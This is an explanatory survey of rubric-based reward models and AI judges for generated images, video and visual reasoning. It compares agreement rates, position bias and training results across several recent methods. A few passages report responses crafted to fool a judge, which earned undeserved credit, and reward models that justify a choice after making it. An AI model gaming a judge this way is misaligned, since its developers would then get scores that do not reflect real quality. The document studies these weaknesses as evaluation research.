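GPT-4o agreed with the annotator more than 80% of the time on 44% of the 48 criteria measured, and less than half the time on 10%. It was reliable on colour, with 98% agreement on whether a cane was white, but poor on shape, arrangement and material. Agreement on the stern of a Keralan racing boat was 43%. An image passed only if it met every criterion. The annotator passed none of the 50 boat pictures, while GPT-4o passed 17%.

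Text is easier to check, even when it is about images. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 written descriptions correctly identified what was in a picture, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.8% of them. Yu and colleagues, whose policy answers questions about images, hide the image from the judge so that it cannot use the image to fill in an answer missing from the response. This is impossible when the policy generates a picture, because the judge has to see the picture to grade it.

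Some recent results on generated images are much better than GPT-4o's. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 94.5% of verdicts about whether images met the criteria for their context. The comparison covered only 100 images, and the agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the criteria the images met. If the images met 90% of the criteria, a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with people 90% of the time.

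A judge that agrees closely with people on average can also be less reliable on particular kinds of detail. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash's scores for 500 images correlated at 0.87 with human ratings, but agreement was weaker on prompts that depended on exact lettering and fine layout. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language judge agreed well with people on relevance to the prompt and on aesthetics, but was too lenient about unreadable text, glitches along edges and misaligned layouts. Training against such a judge would give the policy little reward for fixing those defects.

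A judge may also see the picture clearly but ignore the criterion. Vu and colleagues showed judges the outputs of two to four competing methods and asked which was best on one named criterion, taking the source paper's claim as the correct answer. The best of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the claimed winner 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. Two human raters chose it 62.5% and 68.2% of the time on a subset of the questions. When Vu and colleagues replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the six judges they tested kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

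That result is partly to be expected, because the claimed winner is almost always the paper's own method or a variant of it, which may look better in most respects. An overall impression therefore often leads to the right answer. But if judges work from an overall impression, five criteria provide much less information than five independent judgments would. The same six judges also changed their answers with the order of the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same output in every order on only 64.7% of questions, and the smallest judge did so on 20.4%.

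### What time adds in video and sound

A video rubric has to describe events as well as appearances. For the prompt "a waiter fills a glass with water, then sets down the jug", a clip in which the glass is full from the first frame would meet the criterion "the glass is full". The rubric also needs criteria for order (the glass starts empty), persistence (it stays the same glass) and motion (the water rises as the waiter pours). If the clip has sound, the splashing should start when the water reaches the glass. Sound also has qualities that are hard to put into words, such as the soothing tone of a voice reading a bedtime story.

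A judge is also more likely to miss something in a video, because many vision-language models receive only a sample of its frames. At one frame per second, a judge sees eight of the 192 frames in an eight-second clip that runs at 24 frames per second. If a hand has a sixth finger for five frames, the chance that any sampled frame shows it is only about one in five.

Error rates for single criteria are much scarcer for video and sound than for images. *Omni-Reward* (2025) cites a video benchmark that covers visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, which are broad dimensions rather than checkable criteria. It also found that most reward models offer little support for video and audio. Its benchmark tests reward models on preferences expressed in free text, across nine tasks in text, images, video, audio and 3D. In *Omni-RewardBench*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues similarly describe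 existing benchmarks as mostly about text or limited to two kinds of media. RubricRM does not cover video because Kan and colleagues expect consistency over time to need extra criteria and new ways to score them.

### Earlier ways of scoring images

Early automatic scores measured how closely a picture matched its prompt. CLIPScore, from 2021, uses the CLIP model to turn the picture and the prompt into vectors, then compares them. It often misses errors in how the parts of a scene fit together (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025, *Multimodal RewardBench 2*). If the prompt asks for a red bicycle beside a blue door, a picture of a blue bicycle beside a red door can score nearly as well as a correct one.

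Scalar image reward models such as ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series learn from human choices instead, so nobody has to put quality into words. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the latest in its series, attaches a small network to a vision-language model and trains it on a new dataset, HPDv3. Most pairs of images had 9 to 19 annotators, who considered aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence, but Ma and colleagues set no fixed standard because they regard preference as subjective.

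HPSv3 predicts a range of likely scores for each image instead of a single score, to account for inconsistent labels. This raised accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. Using a large vision-language model as the base mattered much more, since a CLIP-based version reached only 63.5%. Like other scalar models, HPSv3 gives no reasons for its scores. When Ma and colleagues used several scalar models to pick the best image over repeated rounds of refinement, selection by PickScore led to oversaturated colours, a preference that its scores alone could not have revealed.

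*VisionReward* (2024) makes the reasons visible by scoring every image or video on the same list of yes-or-no questions. It learns a weight for each question by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to human preferences, so nobody has to guess the weights. Each "yes" adds that question's weight to the score. Suppose correct hands have a weight of 0.9 and a sharp background has 0.2. A picture with correct hands and a blurred background then scores 0.7 higher than one with incorrect hands and a sharp background, which gives it a 67% chance of being preferred. But the weights are the same for every prompt, so a sharp background adds 0.2 even when the user asked for a blurred one. *RubricRL* describes a similar weakness in rewards that combine separate models for prompt match, lettering and realism, where hand-set weights can suit some prompts and fail on others.

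The closest predecessors of today's image rubrics are lists of questions written for each prompt. In TIFA, which Yushi Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, and a second model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of correct answers. Some questions make sense only if others have the right answer. For example, a bicycle's colour can be checked only if the picture contains a bicycle. The Davidsonian Scene Graph, by Jaemin Cho and colleagues, therefore records these dependencies and gives no credit for the colour if the bicycle is missing.

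Both methods adapt to the prompt and show which detail is wrong. But their questions come only from the prompt, so they don't check for flaws it doesn't mention, such as a sixth finger or an unnatural laugh. Their scores are also limited by how accurately the model answering the questions can perceive the output.

### Two benchmarks and a fall in accuracy

HPDv3 contains 1.17 million comparisons between images, including real photographs and outputs from 16 generators. Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) was designed to be hard and has 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, mixing text with images, and reasoning about images.

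To build the three generation tasks, Hu and colleagues had nine judges compare each pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair, and Hu and colleagues removed those without a clear preference. Annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time on the remaining image-generation pairs. This figure is high partly because of the filtering, so it overstates how much people agree about images in general.

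On the same pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 74.4% of the time. It did better when the two images came from different generators (79.7%) than when they came from the same one (70.4%). The lower figure is more relevant to training, because GRPO compares outputs from a single policy. The reasoning task showed another bias, towards answers with images. When one answer had images and the other was text only, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time if they preferred the answer with images and 38.9% if they preferred the text.

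Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, put results from both benchmarks side by side, with MMRB2 limited here to image generation:

| Evaluator | HPDv3 | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 76.6% | 75.1% |

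HPSv3 drops by almost 17 points, from the top of the table to the middle, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lose less than two points each. The filter makes MMRB2's pairs harder, which probably explains some of HPSv3's drop. Qwen3-VL-8B, a judge of similar size, loses about 10 points. The rest may come from differences between MMRB2 and HPSv3's training data. Hu and colleagues suggest that preference-trained models lose accuracy on images from newer and more capable generators, and MMRB2 has many of those. A scalar model's accuracy on its own test set is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be on images from newer generators.

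### The case for one shared rubric

A single well-made rubric might be enough if most criteria apply to most pictures. Many criteria can adapt by referring to the prompt. "Any lettering the prompt asks for is present and correctly spelled" works for a shop sign. Landscapes pass it automatically, so it has no effect on GRPO training for those prompts. "The proportions suit the requested style" applies to both a cubist cellist and a portrait photo.

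Tian and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Their method generates criteria for individual preference pairs, then merges them into one rubric per task, which the judge uses for every prompt. On MMRB2's image-generation pairs, the shared rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 75.1% to 78.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 57.6% to 62.7%. Across four sets of preference pairs and three judges, the gains ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points. Kao and colleagues' AutoRubric-T2I also relies on a shared set of rules.

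These gains were measured against the same judge without a rubric, so they show that a shared rubric helps, but not that it works as well as one written for the prompt. Fixed weights also remain a problem, since a poster that is mostly text needs more weight on lettering than a street scene with one small sign. A shared rubric also cannot supply facts about a particular subject. "The instrument is depicted accurately" works only if the judge already knows that a mridangam has a black membrane. A rubric written for that prompt could include this fact, if its author knew it. For everyday subjects, a shared rubric may work almost as well as a prompt-specific one, though neither would have helped GPT-4o recognise a valid braille cell.

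## Generating rubrics for image tasks with unmodified models

A developer can ask an existing model to write a rubric for an image task without fine-tuning it. The rubric depends on the model's input, which may be only the prompt, a pair of images with a human preference, or several correct solutions to the same problem.

### A checklist from the prompt

*RubricRL* uses only the prompt. One model, OpenAI's o4-mini, both writes the criteria and grades the images:

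1. Give o4-mini the prompt and a list of eight aspects to consider, such as object counts, spatial relations, lettering and style. Ask for up to ten criteria.
2. Repeat the request several times with the aspects in a different order, so that those at the top of the list don't dominate, and pool the results.
3. Have o4-mini choose the ten most relevant and critical criteria from the pool.
4. Show o4-mini each generated image with one criterion at a time, and record a 1 if the image meets it and a 0 if not.
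5. Use the average of the ten marks as the reward.

The instructions for the first step include a sample rubric for a photo of a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater. Its seven criteria cover the number of cats, the number of dogs, the cat's colour, the sweater's stripes, the dog kicking or dribbling the ball, the setting and the overall quality. None requires the cat to play, so a picture of the cat asleep beside the pitch could meet all seven.

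The paper's formula averages the criteria equally, so each is worth a tenth of the reward and only the choice of criteria adapts to the prompt. The abstract, however, describes a "prompt-adaptive weighting mechanism" that emphasises the most relevant aspects.

The main test is GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The RubricRL researchers trained four image generators with this reward and with six others, keeping the rest of the training setup the same:

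| Generator | Before training | Best rival reward | RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.762 | 0.809 (CLIPScore) | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.524 | 0.573 (UnifiedReward) | 0.601 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.841 | 0.854 (X-Omni) | 0.909 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.812 | 0.852 (CLIPScore) | 0.897 |

Phi3 and Qwen2.5 are language models adapted to produce images piece by piece, while the other two are diffusion models, which start from noise and gradually refine it into an image. RubricRL ranked first with all four.

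GenEval is a favourable test for this method, though. The instructions for choosing the final ten criteria reserve six or seven places for "GenEval-priority" qualities, such as object identity, colour, position and number. The rest go to qualities linked to DPG-Bench, the paper's other benchmark. People who use image generators care about these qualities too, but the rival rewards had no such guidance. RubricRL's lead with Phi3 was smaller on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. Phi3 scored 81.3 out of 100 before training, 84.9 with the best rival reward and 86.1 with RubricRL.

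Ten annotators also checked 1,000 criteria for 100 prompts. They found that 98.1% fitted the prompt and fewer than 1% added a requirement the prompt didn't contain. They agreed with o4-mini's verdicts 94.8% of the time. These checks can catch a bad criterion or a wrong verdict, but not a missing criterion like the one about the cat. Using o4-mini for both jobs doesn't solve this, because if it overlooks a defect when writing the rubric, it doesn't have to check for that defect when grading.

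The judge's mistakes also hurt the weakest generators most. Phi3's counting score rose from 0.456 to 0.613, but the small Qwen2.5 model's slipped from 0.250 to 0.247. The researchers attribute the drop to o4-mini miscounting objects in poor images, such as overlapping zebras and tangled bicycles.

With Phi3, the GenEval score rose from 0.787 with four rubric criteria to 0.833 with eight and 0.847 with ten, then fell slightly to 0.843 with twelve. Binary marks did better than continuous ones (0.847 against 0.817). Fan and colleagues found that continuous scores ranked text responses more accurately, but they took their scores from the judge's probabilities and measured ranking accuracy, not the results of training.

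### Criteria from preference pairs

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* starts from image pairs with known preferences, so its criteria can cover flaws that the prompt doesn't mention. As few as 100 pairs are enough, according to the paper.

The method builds on Xie and colleagues' Auto-Rubric for text. For each pair of images, a vision-language model writes five candidate rubrics, checks them against the same pair and revises any that lead it to choose the wrong image, up to five times. About 87% of candidates pass on the first attempt, and fewer than 4% never pass. As with OpenRubrics' filter, the high pass rate is weak evidence of quality, because the model wrote each rubric to justify the same answer used to check it.

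A model then merges the surviving candidates into one shared rubric for the task. The training algorithm uses this cached rubric for every prompt, so only the candidates are prompt-specific, although the abstract uses "prompt-specific" to describe the rubrics.

The merged rubric for image generation has ten themes, each with four points to check. The themes are architecture, lighting, texture, anatomy, composition, signs of AI generation, backgrounds, lettering, colour and fine detail. The rubric doesn't cover whether the picture shows what the prompt requested, though the judge also receives the prompt and can still take this into account. Several points are appropriate only if the user wants realism. For example, the point against impossible geometry would count against a cubist portrait.

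During training, the policy generates two images for each prompt, and the judge ranks them using the rubric, with no ties allowed. The preferred image receives a reward of 1 and the other −0.1. Because the judge gives one overall verdict, its written explanation is the only indication of which of the ten themes decided a comparison.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, also learn one rubric for all prompts from preference pairs, but they score every criterion separately and fit the weights to human choices. The judge looks at one image and answers whether it meets rule j. The method takes the probability p_j that the judge assigns to "yes", and adds up the results:

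$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{20} w_j \, p_j$$

If the rule "all requested objects are present" has a weight of 2, and the judge's probabilities are 0.9 for image A and 0.4 for image B, that rule puts A ahead by 1.0. Kao and colleagues fit the weights with the Bradley-Terry model, as VisionReward does for its fixed list of questions. The fitting procedure looks for weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

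where Δ_i is the preferred image's score minus the other image's score in pair i. The first term is the usual loss for a scalar reward model. The second penalises large weights, and it pushes the weight of a rule that adds little to the predictions all the way to zero. The constant λ controls how strict this pruning is.

Unlike VisionReward, AutoRubric-T2I also searches for the criteria. It starts with 256 preference pairs, from which Gemini 3 Flash extracts a first set of rules. After fitting a weight for each rule, it finds pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and prompts Gemini with 16 of them to identify what the rules are missing. It then adds the new rules and fits the weights again. After ten rounds, it uses the set of up to 20 rules that did best on separate validation pairs. The method drops any rule with a negative weight, because a criterion that lowers the score when an image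 meets it is hard to interpret.

On MMRB2's image-generation pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 62.5% accuracy with these rules and 59.4% when it compared the two images directly. When it rated each image without rules, it scored only 26.5%, mostly because it gave so many ties. Counting each tie as half a correct answer raises that to 58.0%. The rules therefore added three to five points. Gemini 3 Flash gained even less, going from 70.8% in direct comparisons to 71.4% with the better of two rule sets. For a strong judge, the main benefit of the rules is that each image gets its own score, which GRPO needs.

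The rubric from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reached 62.7% on MMRB2 with the same Qwen3-VL-8B judge. One overall comparison was about as accurate as 20 weighted checks per image, although the two papers report different baselines for this judge. The weighted rules are easier to inspect but require a lot of computation. Scoring four images for each of 10,000 prompts takes 800,000 checks.

RubricRL needs half as many checks per image and writes new criteria for each prompt, but it can't learn that people care more about hands than about backgrounds. AutoRubric-T2I can, but Kao and colleagues warn that the weights may not suit unusual prompts, such as those that are mostly typography. They suggest refitting the weights on a small sample of images from such prompts. They don't include RubricRL in their experiments, so there is no direct test of whether learned weights help more than prompt-specific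 criteria.

### The position-bias test

Position bias is a particular concern for *Auto-Rubric as Reward* because its judge sees two images at once. The paper measures this bias on HPDv3 by running each judge on the test pairs in their original order and again with the images swapped. A judge without position bias would be equally accurate both times.

| Judge | Added help | Original order | Swapped order | Gap (points) |
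|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 |
| | Generated rubric | 86.0% | 54.4% | 31.6 |
| | Rubric and human examples | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | None | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 |
| | Generated rubric | 90.2% | 62.0% | 28.2 |
| | Rubric and human examples | 93.4% | 84.1% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 |
| | Generated rubric | 92.2% | 64.4% | 27.8 |
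| | Rubric and human examples | 95.2% | 86.3% | 8.9 |

A gap can appear only if the preferred image is usually in the same position in the original order. If the preferred image always came first, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 30.2 points would mean that the model picked the first image in about 65% of comparisons. That share would be 64% with a generated rubric and 54% with the examples.

The generated rubric narrowed the accuracy gap between the two orders by 3.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 4.4 for GPT-5 and 2.4 for Gemini. (The paper's text gives a range of 3.0 to 4.8, which doesn't match its table.) This small improvement may have little to do with position, because the rubric made all three judges more accurate, and a judge that makes fewer mistakes has less room for a gap. The share of mistakes that occurred in the swapped order was the same with and without the rubric, at 82% for Gemini, about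 76% for Qwen and about 80% for GPT-5.

Adding human examples had a much larger effect. Compared with the judge alone, the gap fell by 24.3 points for Qwen, 23.3 for GPT-5 and 21.3 for Gemini, and the share of Gemini's mistakes that occurred in the swapped order fell to 74%. Each example consisted of a prompt, two images, the human preference and a reason for it. The researchers selected the examples from a held-out part of the benchmark's training data and added them to the instructions for generating rubrics.

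The experiment can't show how much of this drop is due to the rubric, because no condition gives a judge the examples without a rubric. The examples may also convey what HPDv3's annotators tend to like. Gemini's average accuracy over both orders rose from 78.3% with the rubric to 90.8% with the examples, far above the 76.9% of HPSv3, which was trained on this dataset. A gain this large should be checked independently, and the paper's main results don't include this variant.

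The judge's prompt already includes an instruction to ignore the order of the images, so the instruction alone is clearly not enough to prevent position bias. Running each comparison in both orders would be a more direct remedy, but the training algorithm makes only one call per pair. Position bias does less harm in training than in a comparison of two different models, because both images come from the same policy and neither is systematically shown first. The bias then mostly adds noise by sometimes giving the worse image the reward of 1.

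### What the rubric adds to the judge

A strong judge can improve an image generator without any rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* tests this by training FLUX.1-dev on the same judges' preferences with and without the generated rubric. Before training, the generator scored 0.66 on GenEval, lower than in RubricRL's experiments, which used different settings.

| Judge | GenEval, judge alone | GenEval, judge with rubric |
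|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.80 |

With Gemini as the judge, the score rose by 0.14 with the rubric and 0.11 without it. The choice of judge mattered more than the rubric, since Gemini without a rubric led to a better generator than Qwen with one. The differences between the two columns are small, and the paper reports no margin of error for them.

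The rubric accounted for a larger share of the improvement in BAGEL, another image generator. Gemini's preferences alone raised BAGEL's GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.87, and adding the rubric raised it to 0.92. The rubric made almost no difference for image editing. On GEdit-Bench, where GPT-5 rates edits from 1 to 10, the editing model's score rose from 7.54 to 7.79 with Gemini's preferences alone and to 7.85 with the rubric added.

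RubricRL has no such baseline. It was not compared with a reward based on an overall rating from o4-mini, so its lead could come from the rubric, the judge or both. With Phi3 as the generator, replacing o4-mini with Qwen2.5-VL judges of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters lowered the GenEval score from 0.847 to 0.791, 0.796 and 0.812. CLIPScore, an older metric that uses no rubric and takes far less compute, led to 0.809, which is better than the two smaller judges did with ten prompt-specific criteria.

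Kao and colleagues held the judge constant and changed the rules. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, using either their own weighted rules or equally weighted ones from AutoRule, an earlier method for text that they adapted to images. TIIF and UniGenBench++ both test how well an image follows its instructions. The scores below are for rules learned from HPDv3:

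| Reward | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Selecting and weighting the rules added 0.6 to 2.5 points over AutoRule. Both sets of rules did better than HPSv3, which made the generator worse on UniGenBench++. In a separate test, 30 people chose the best of four images, each from a different version of the generator. They picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, above the 25% expected by chance, but the test used only 20 prompts.

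A rubric written by one model can also help another. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged HPDv3 pairs with rubrics from three different generators. Its accuracy was 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one from Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with one from GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own. Qwen's rubric thus raised accuracy by 1.6 points, just under half the 3.3-point gain from Gemini's own rubric, although the paper reports more than half. The ranking of the three generators is uncertain because Gemini's results vary between experiments by about as much as the generators differ. In the paper's main experiment, it scored 76.6% without a rubric and 78.3% with its own. It is safer to conclude that all three rubrics helped.

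Developers might improve this method's accuracy by generating more candidate rubrics. With Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on HPDv3 was 69.8% with one candidate per preference pair, 70.2% with five, 72.1% with ten and 74.4% with 20. The researchers use five by default to save computation, but they generate the candidates only once and use the merged rubric for every later comparison. The extra computation could therefore be worthwhile in a long training run.

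### Rubrics for reasoning about images

When a model answers questions about images rather than generating images, a program can often check the final answer but not whether the reasoning supports it. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a folding door made of identical rhombuses. Each side is 0.4 units long, one angle is 60 degrees, and the door is 8 units wide when open. The expected number of rhombuses is 20. In one attempt, a model divides 8 by 0.4 to get 20, halves this to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then answers 20. Another attempt reaches 20 by consistent steps, but a reward based only on the final answer scores both attempts the same.

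Their method, AutoRubric-R1V, builds a rubric for each problem from the policy's own work. The policy attempts the problem several times, and the method keeps only the attempts with the correct answer. A language model compares these and lists the steps that recur. Those steps become the criteria, or checkpoints, and an unmodified judge, GPT-OSS-20B, checks new attempts against them. It reads only the text of an attempt, because the checkpoints already contain what it needs to know about the image. The reward combines the two checks:

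$$r = \lambda \, r_{\text{answer}} + (1-\lambda) \, r_{\text{rubric}}$$

Here r_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r_rubric is the share of checkpoints met, and λ sets their relative weight. If λ is 0.5, a correct answer that meets one of three checkpoints earns 0.67, and one that meets all three earns 1.

This approach works without human annotators or a stronger model, but the policy must already be able to solve the problem. If no attempt is correct, there are no steps to compare. Jia and colleagues obtained rubrics for 26,144 of 38,870 training problems (67%), with an average of 3.5 checkpoints each. Also, if most correct attempts include the same unnecessary step, that step can become a checkpoint, and a shorter solution then loses marks for skipping it.

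The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy on six benchmarks and more faithful reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the policy in these experiments, answered 49.0% of questions correctly on average. That figure fell to 45.2% when counting only correct answers that agreed with the model's reasoning.

Yu and colleagues write rubrics for the same kind of task but use stronger models instead of the policy's own attempts. Several leading models each draft a rubric from the question, the image and a reference answer. Before finishing its draft, each model must confirm that the reference answer meets every essential criterion, so that a faulty criterion doesn't cause a correct response to fail. Another model call then merges the drafts, keeping criteria that most of them share and removing duplicates. The rubrics have about three criteria per question, and a program can check 61% of them.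 Unlike AutoRubric-R1V, this method can produce a rubric for a problem that the policy has never solved.

The rubric generators are unmodified, but the judge was trained with reinforcement learning. Before training, it handled 71.7% of criteria correctly, partly because it often chose the wrong way to check them. Training raised this to 95.0%. The reference verdicts came from a vote among leading models rather than from people, so the figure measures agreement with those models.

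Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three question sets, once with the rubric reward and once with a reward for the final answer alone. The model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training. Answer-only rewards raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and rubric rewards to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, a gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points over answer-only rewards. All six scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run by its average on the same benchmarks.

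They also used 1,000 deliberately faulty responses to test whether hiding the image and the target values from the judge helps. Some of these responses worked through a problem but never stated a final answer. The judge gave them undeserved credit 11.5% of the time under the normal procedure, which hides both, 14.1% when it could see the image, and 15.7% when nothing was hidden. Its accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% in all three conditions, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the difference. Responses written to fool the judge were the hardest to catch, earning undeserved credit 18.0% of the time under the normal procedure and 22.4% when nothing was hidden.

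## Training reward models to write and apply their own rubrics

Yu and colleagues trained their judge but used unmodified models to write the rubrics. A developer can also train a single model to do both jobs. The model reads a prompt and two outputs, writes a rubric, grades each output against it and picks a winner. If a small model can do this well, it costs far less to run than a leading commercial one.

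Training a reward model to write its own rubrics is difficult because a preference pair records which picture people chose, but not which criteria should have decided the choice. If developers reward the model only for choosing the right picture, nothing checks its rubric, and the model can choose first and then write criteria to justify its choice.

### How RubricRM learns

RubricRM, the image reward model from Kan and colleagues, learns from rubrics that a larger model writes to explain human choices. (It is unrelated to Rubric-RM, the similarly named text model from Liu and colleagues.) The data consist of 31,835 preference pairs for image generation and 30,695 for editing, and each task gets its own model:

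1. Show the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prompt, both images and the human choice. Ask it for a rubric with weighted criteria, and for a score from 0 to 4 for each image on each criterion.
2. Discard the example if the weights don't add up to 100%, a score is out of range, or the weighted total favours the image that people rejected.
3. Fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters, to reproduce the teacher's rubric and scores. This model sees the prompt and the images but not the human choice. About half of the examples go into this step.
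4. Train the model further with GRPO on the other 15,000 examples for each task.

The teacher's input includes the human choice because the teacher would otherwise often choose differently, and step 2 would then discard the example. But as with OpenRubrics' filter, passing step 2 is only weak evidence that the rubric is good.

After training, RubricRM works without the teacher. For an image prompt describing a flooded cranberry bog with geese flying in a V, it wrote criteria for the required content (30%), realism and detail (30%), composition (20%) and logical consistency (20%). Image A scored 4 on every criterion. Image B scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a weighted total of 1.1. Image B's main fault was that its water looked like horizontal stripes, and RubricRM deducted points for the stripes under three of the four criteria. Although RubricRM is instructed to make each criterion assess a distinct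 aspect, it can still penalize a single fault several times.

### A reward for each criterion

In the GRPO stage, Kan and colleagues compare the model's scores with the teacher's on every criterion. The reward depends on the gap between the two images:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, b_i \, \phi_i, \qquad b_i = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_i - \Delta_i^{*}|}{8}$$

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, Δ_i is the model's score for image A minus its score for image B, and Δ_i* is the same gap in the teacher's scores. Gaps run from −4 to 4, so two gaps can differ by at most 8. The factor φ_i is 1 if the model and the teacher both score the same image higher or both give a tie, 0.6 if only one of them gives a tie, and 0.1 if they score opposite images higher.

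One training prompt asked for an overhead shot of a writer creating stories:

| Criterion | Weight | Teacher's scores (A, B) | Model's scores (A, B) | b | φ | b × φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.40 | 1, 4 | 0, 4 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Thematic depiction | 0.30 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| Structural integrity | 0.30 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 |

The model chose image B, which was correct. Its weighted totals were 0.6 for A and 3.1 for B, a wider margin than the teacher's 1.6 and 2.5. A reward for the final choice alone would have given it full marks. But the model preferred B on the theme, where the teacher preferred A, so the reward was only

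$$0.40 \times 0.875 + 0.30 \times 0.0625 + 0.30 \times 0.875 = 0.631$$

Matching the teacher's gap on the theme would have raised this to 0.91.

The reward depends only on the gaps between scores, so if the teacher gives 4 and 2, a model that gives 2 and 0 gets the same reward as one that matches the teacher exactly. GRPO therefore doesn't train the model to make a total of 3.1 mean the same thing in different comparisons. The reward also treats the teacher's scores as correct, so if Gemini exaggerated a flaw to explain a human choice it would not have made itself, GRPO rewards RubricRM for exaggerating the same flaw.

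Kan and colleagues ignore any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.05, so that GRPO doesn't magnify tiny differences between them. In a run without this filter, the average reward collapsed late in training and the responses became much longer.

This stage trains RubricRM only to score. In all eight responses in a group, it grades the images against the teacher's rubric, because the formula only works if the criteria match the teacher's. GRPO therefore never rewards or penalises a rubric that RubricRM wrote. The model learns to write rubrics only by imitating Gemini in step 3, although in use it has to grade against rubrics it wrote itself.

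### RubricRM against scalar models and prompted judges

Kan and colleagues tested image generation on MMRB2 and on GenAI-Bench, a set of about 1,700 pairs from 2024. They also made a cleaner version of GenAI-Bench that keeps only the pairs where three experts agreed with the original label.

| Evaluator | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 (scalar) | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
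| GPT-5.4, prompted | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 72.7% | 66.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| RubricRM, 4 billion parameters | 70.5% | 73.2% | 83.1% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 74.4% on MMRB2, ahead of the larger RubricRM at 72.0%, and the two are nearly level on the other two sets. RubricRM does well on both GenAI-Bench and MMRB2. HPSv3 does better than GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench but much worse on MMRB2, which fits the earlier finding that scalar models lose accuracy on images from newer generators.

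For editing, the larger RubricRM slightly outscored its teacher on MMRB2 (75.4% against 74.9%). It improved most at judging which edit better preserved the source image, scoring 79.7% where leading commercial models scored between 63% and 72%. On a benchmark released with EditReward, another reward model for edits, it scored 81.2% on sets of two edits but only 19.6% on sets of four, below the 25.2% of an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. That could matter in training, where GRPO requires ranking a whole group, but Kan and colleagues did not use RubricRM to train an image generator.

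### Whether the rubrics cause the gain

Training on this much preference data could improve a model even without rubrics. To test this, Kan and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same pairs to name the winner without writing a rubric. Half of their results are below. EditScore's benchmark is the set of 3,072 edit pairs that includes the test of source preservation.

| Model and test | Untrained | Labels only | Rubrics, fine-tuned | Rubrics, after GRPO |
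|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MMRB2 generation | 63.3% | 65.1% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| 4B, MMRB2 editing | 64.7% | 69.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| 4B, EditScore's benchmark | 72.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 85.5% |
| 9B, MMRB2 generation | 66.9% | 66.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| 9B, MMRB2 editing | 64.4% | 69.2% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 9B, EditScore's benchmark | 72.0% | 83.9% | 85.1% | 85.6% |

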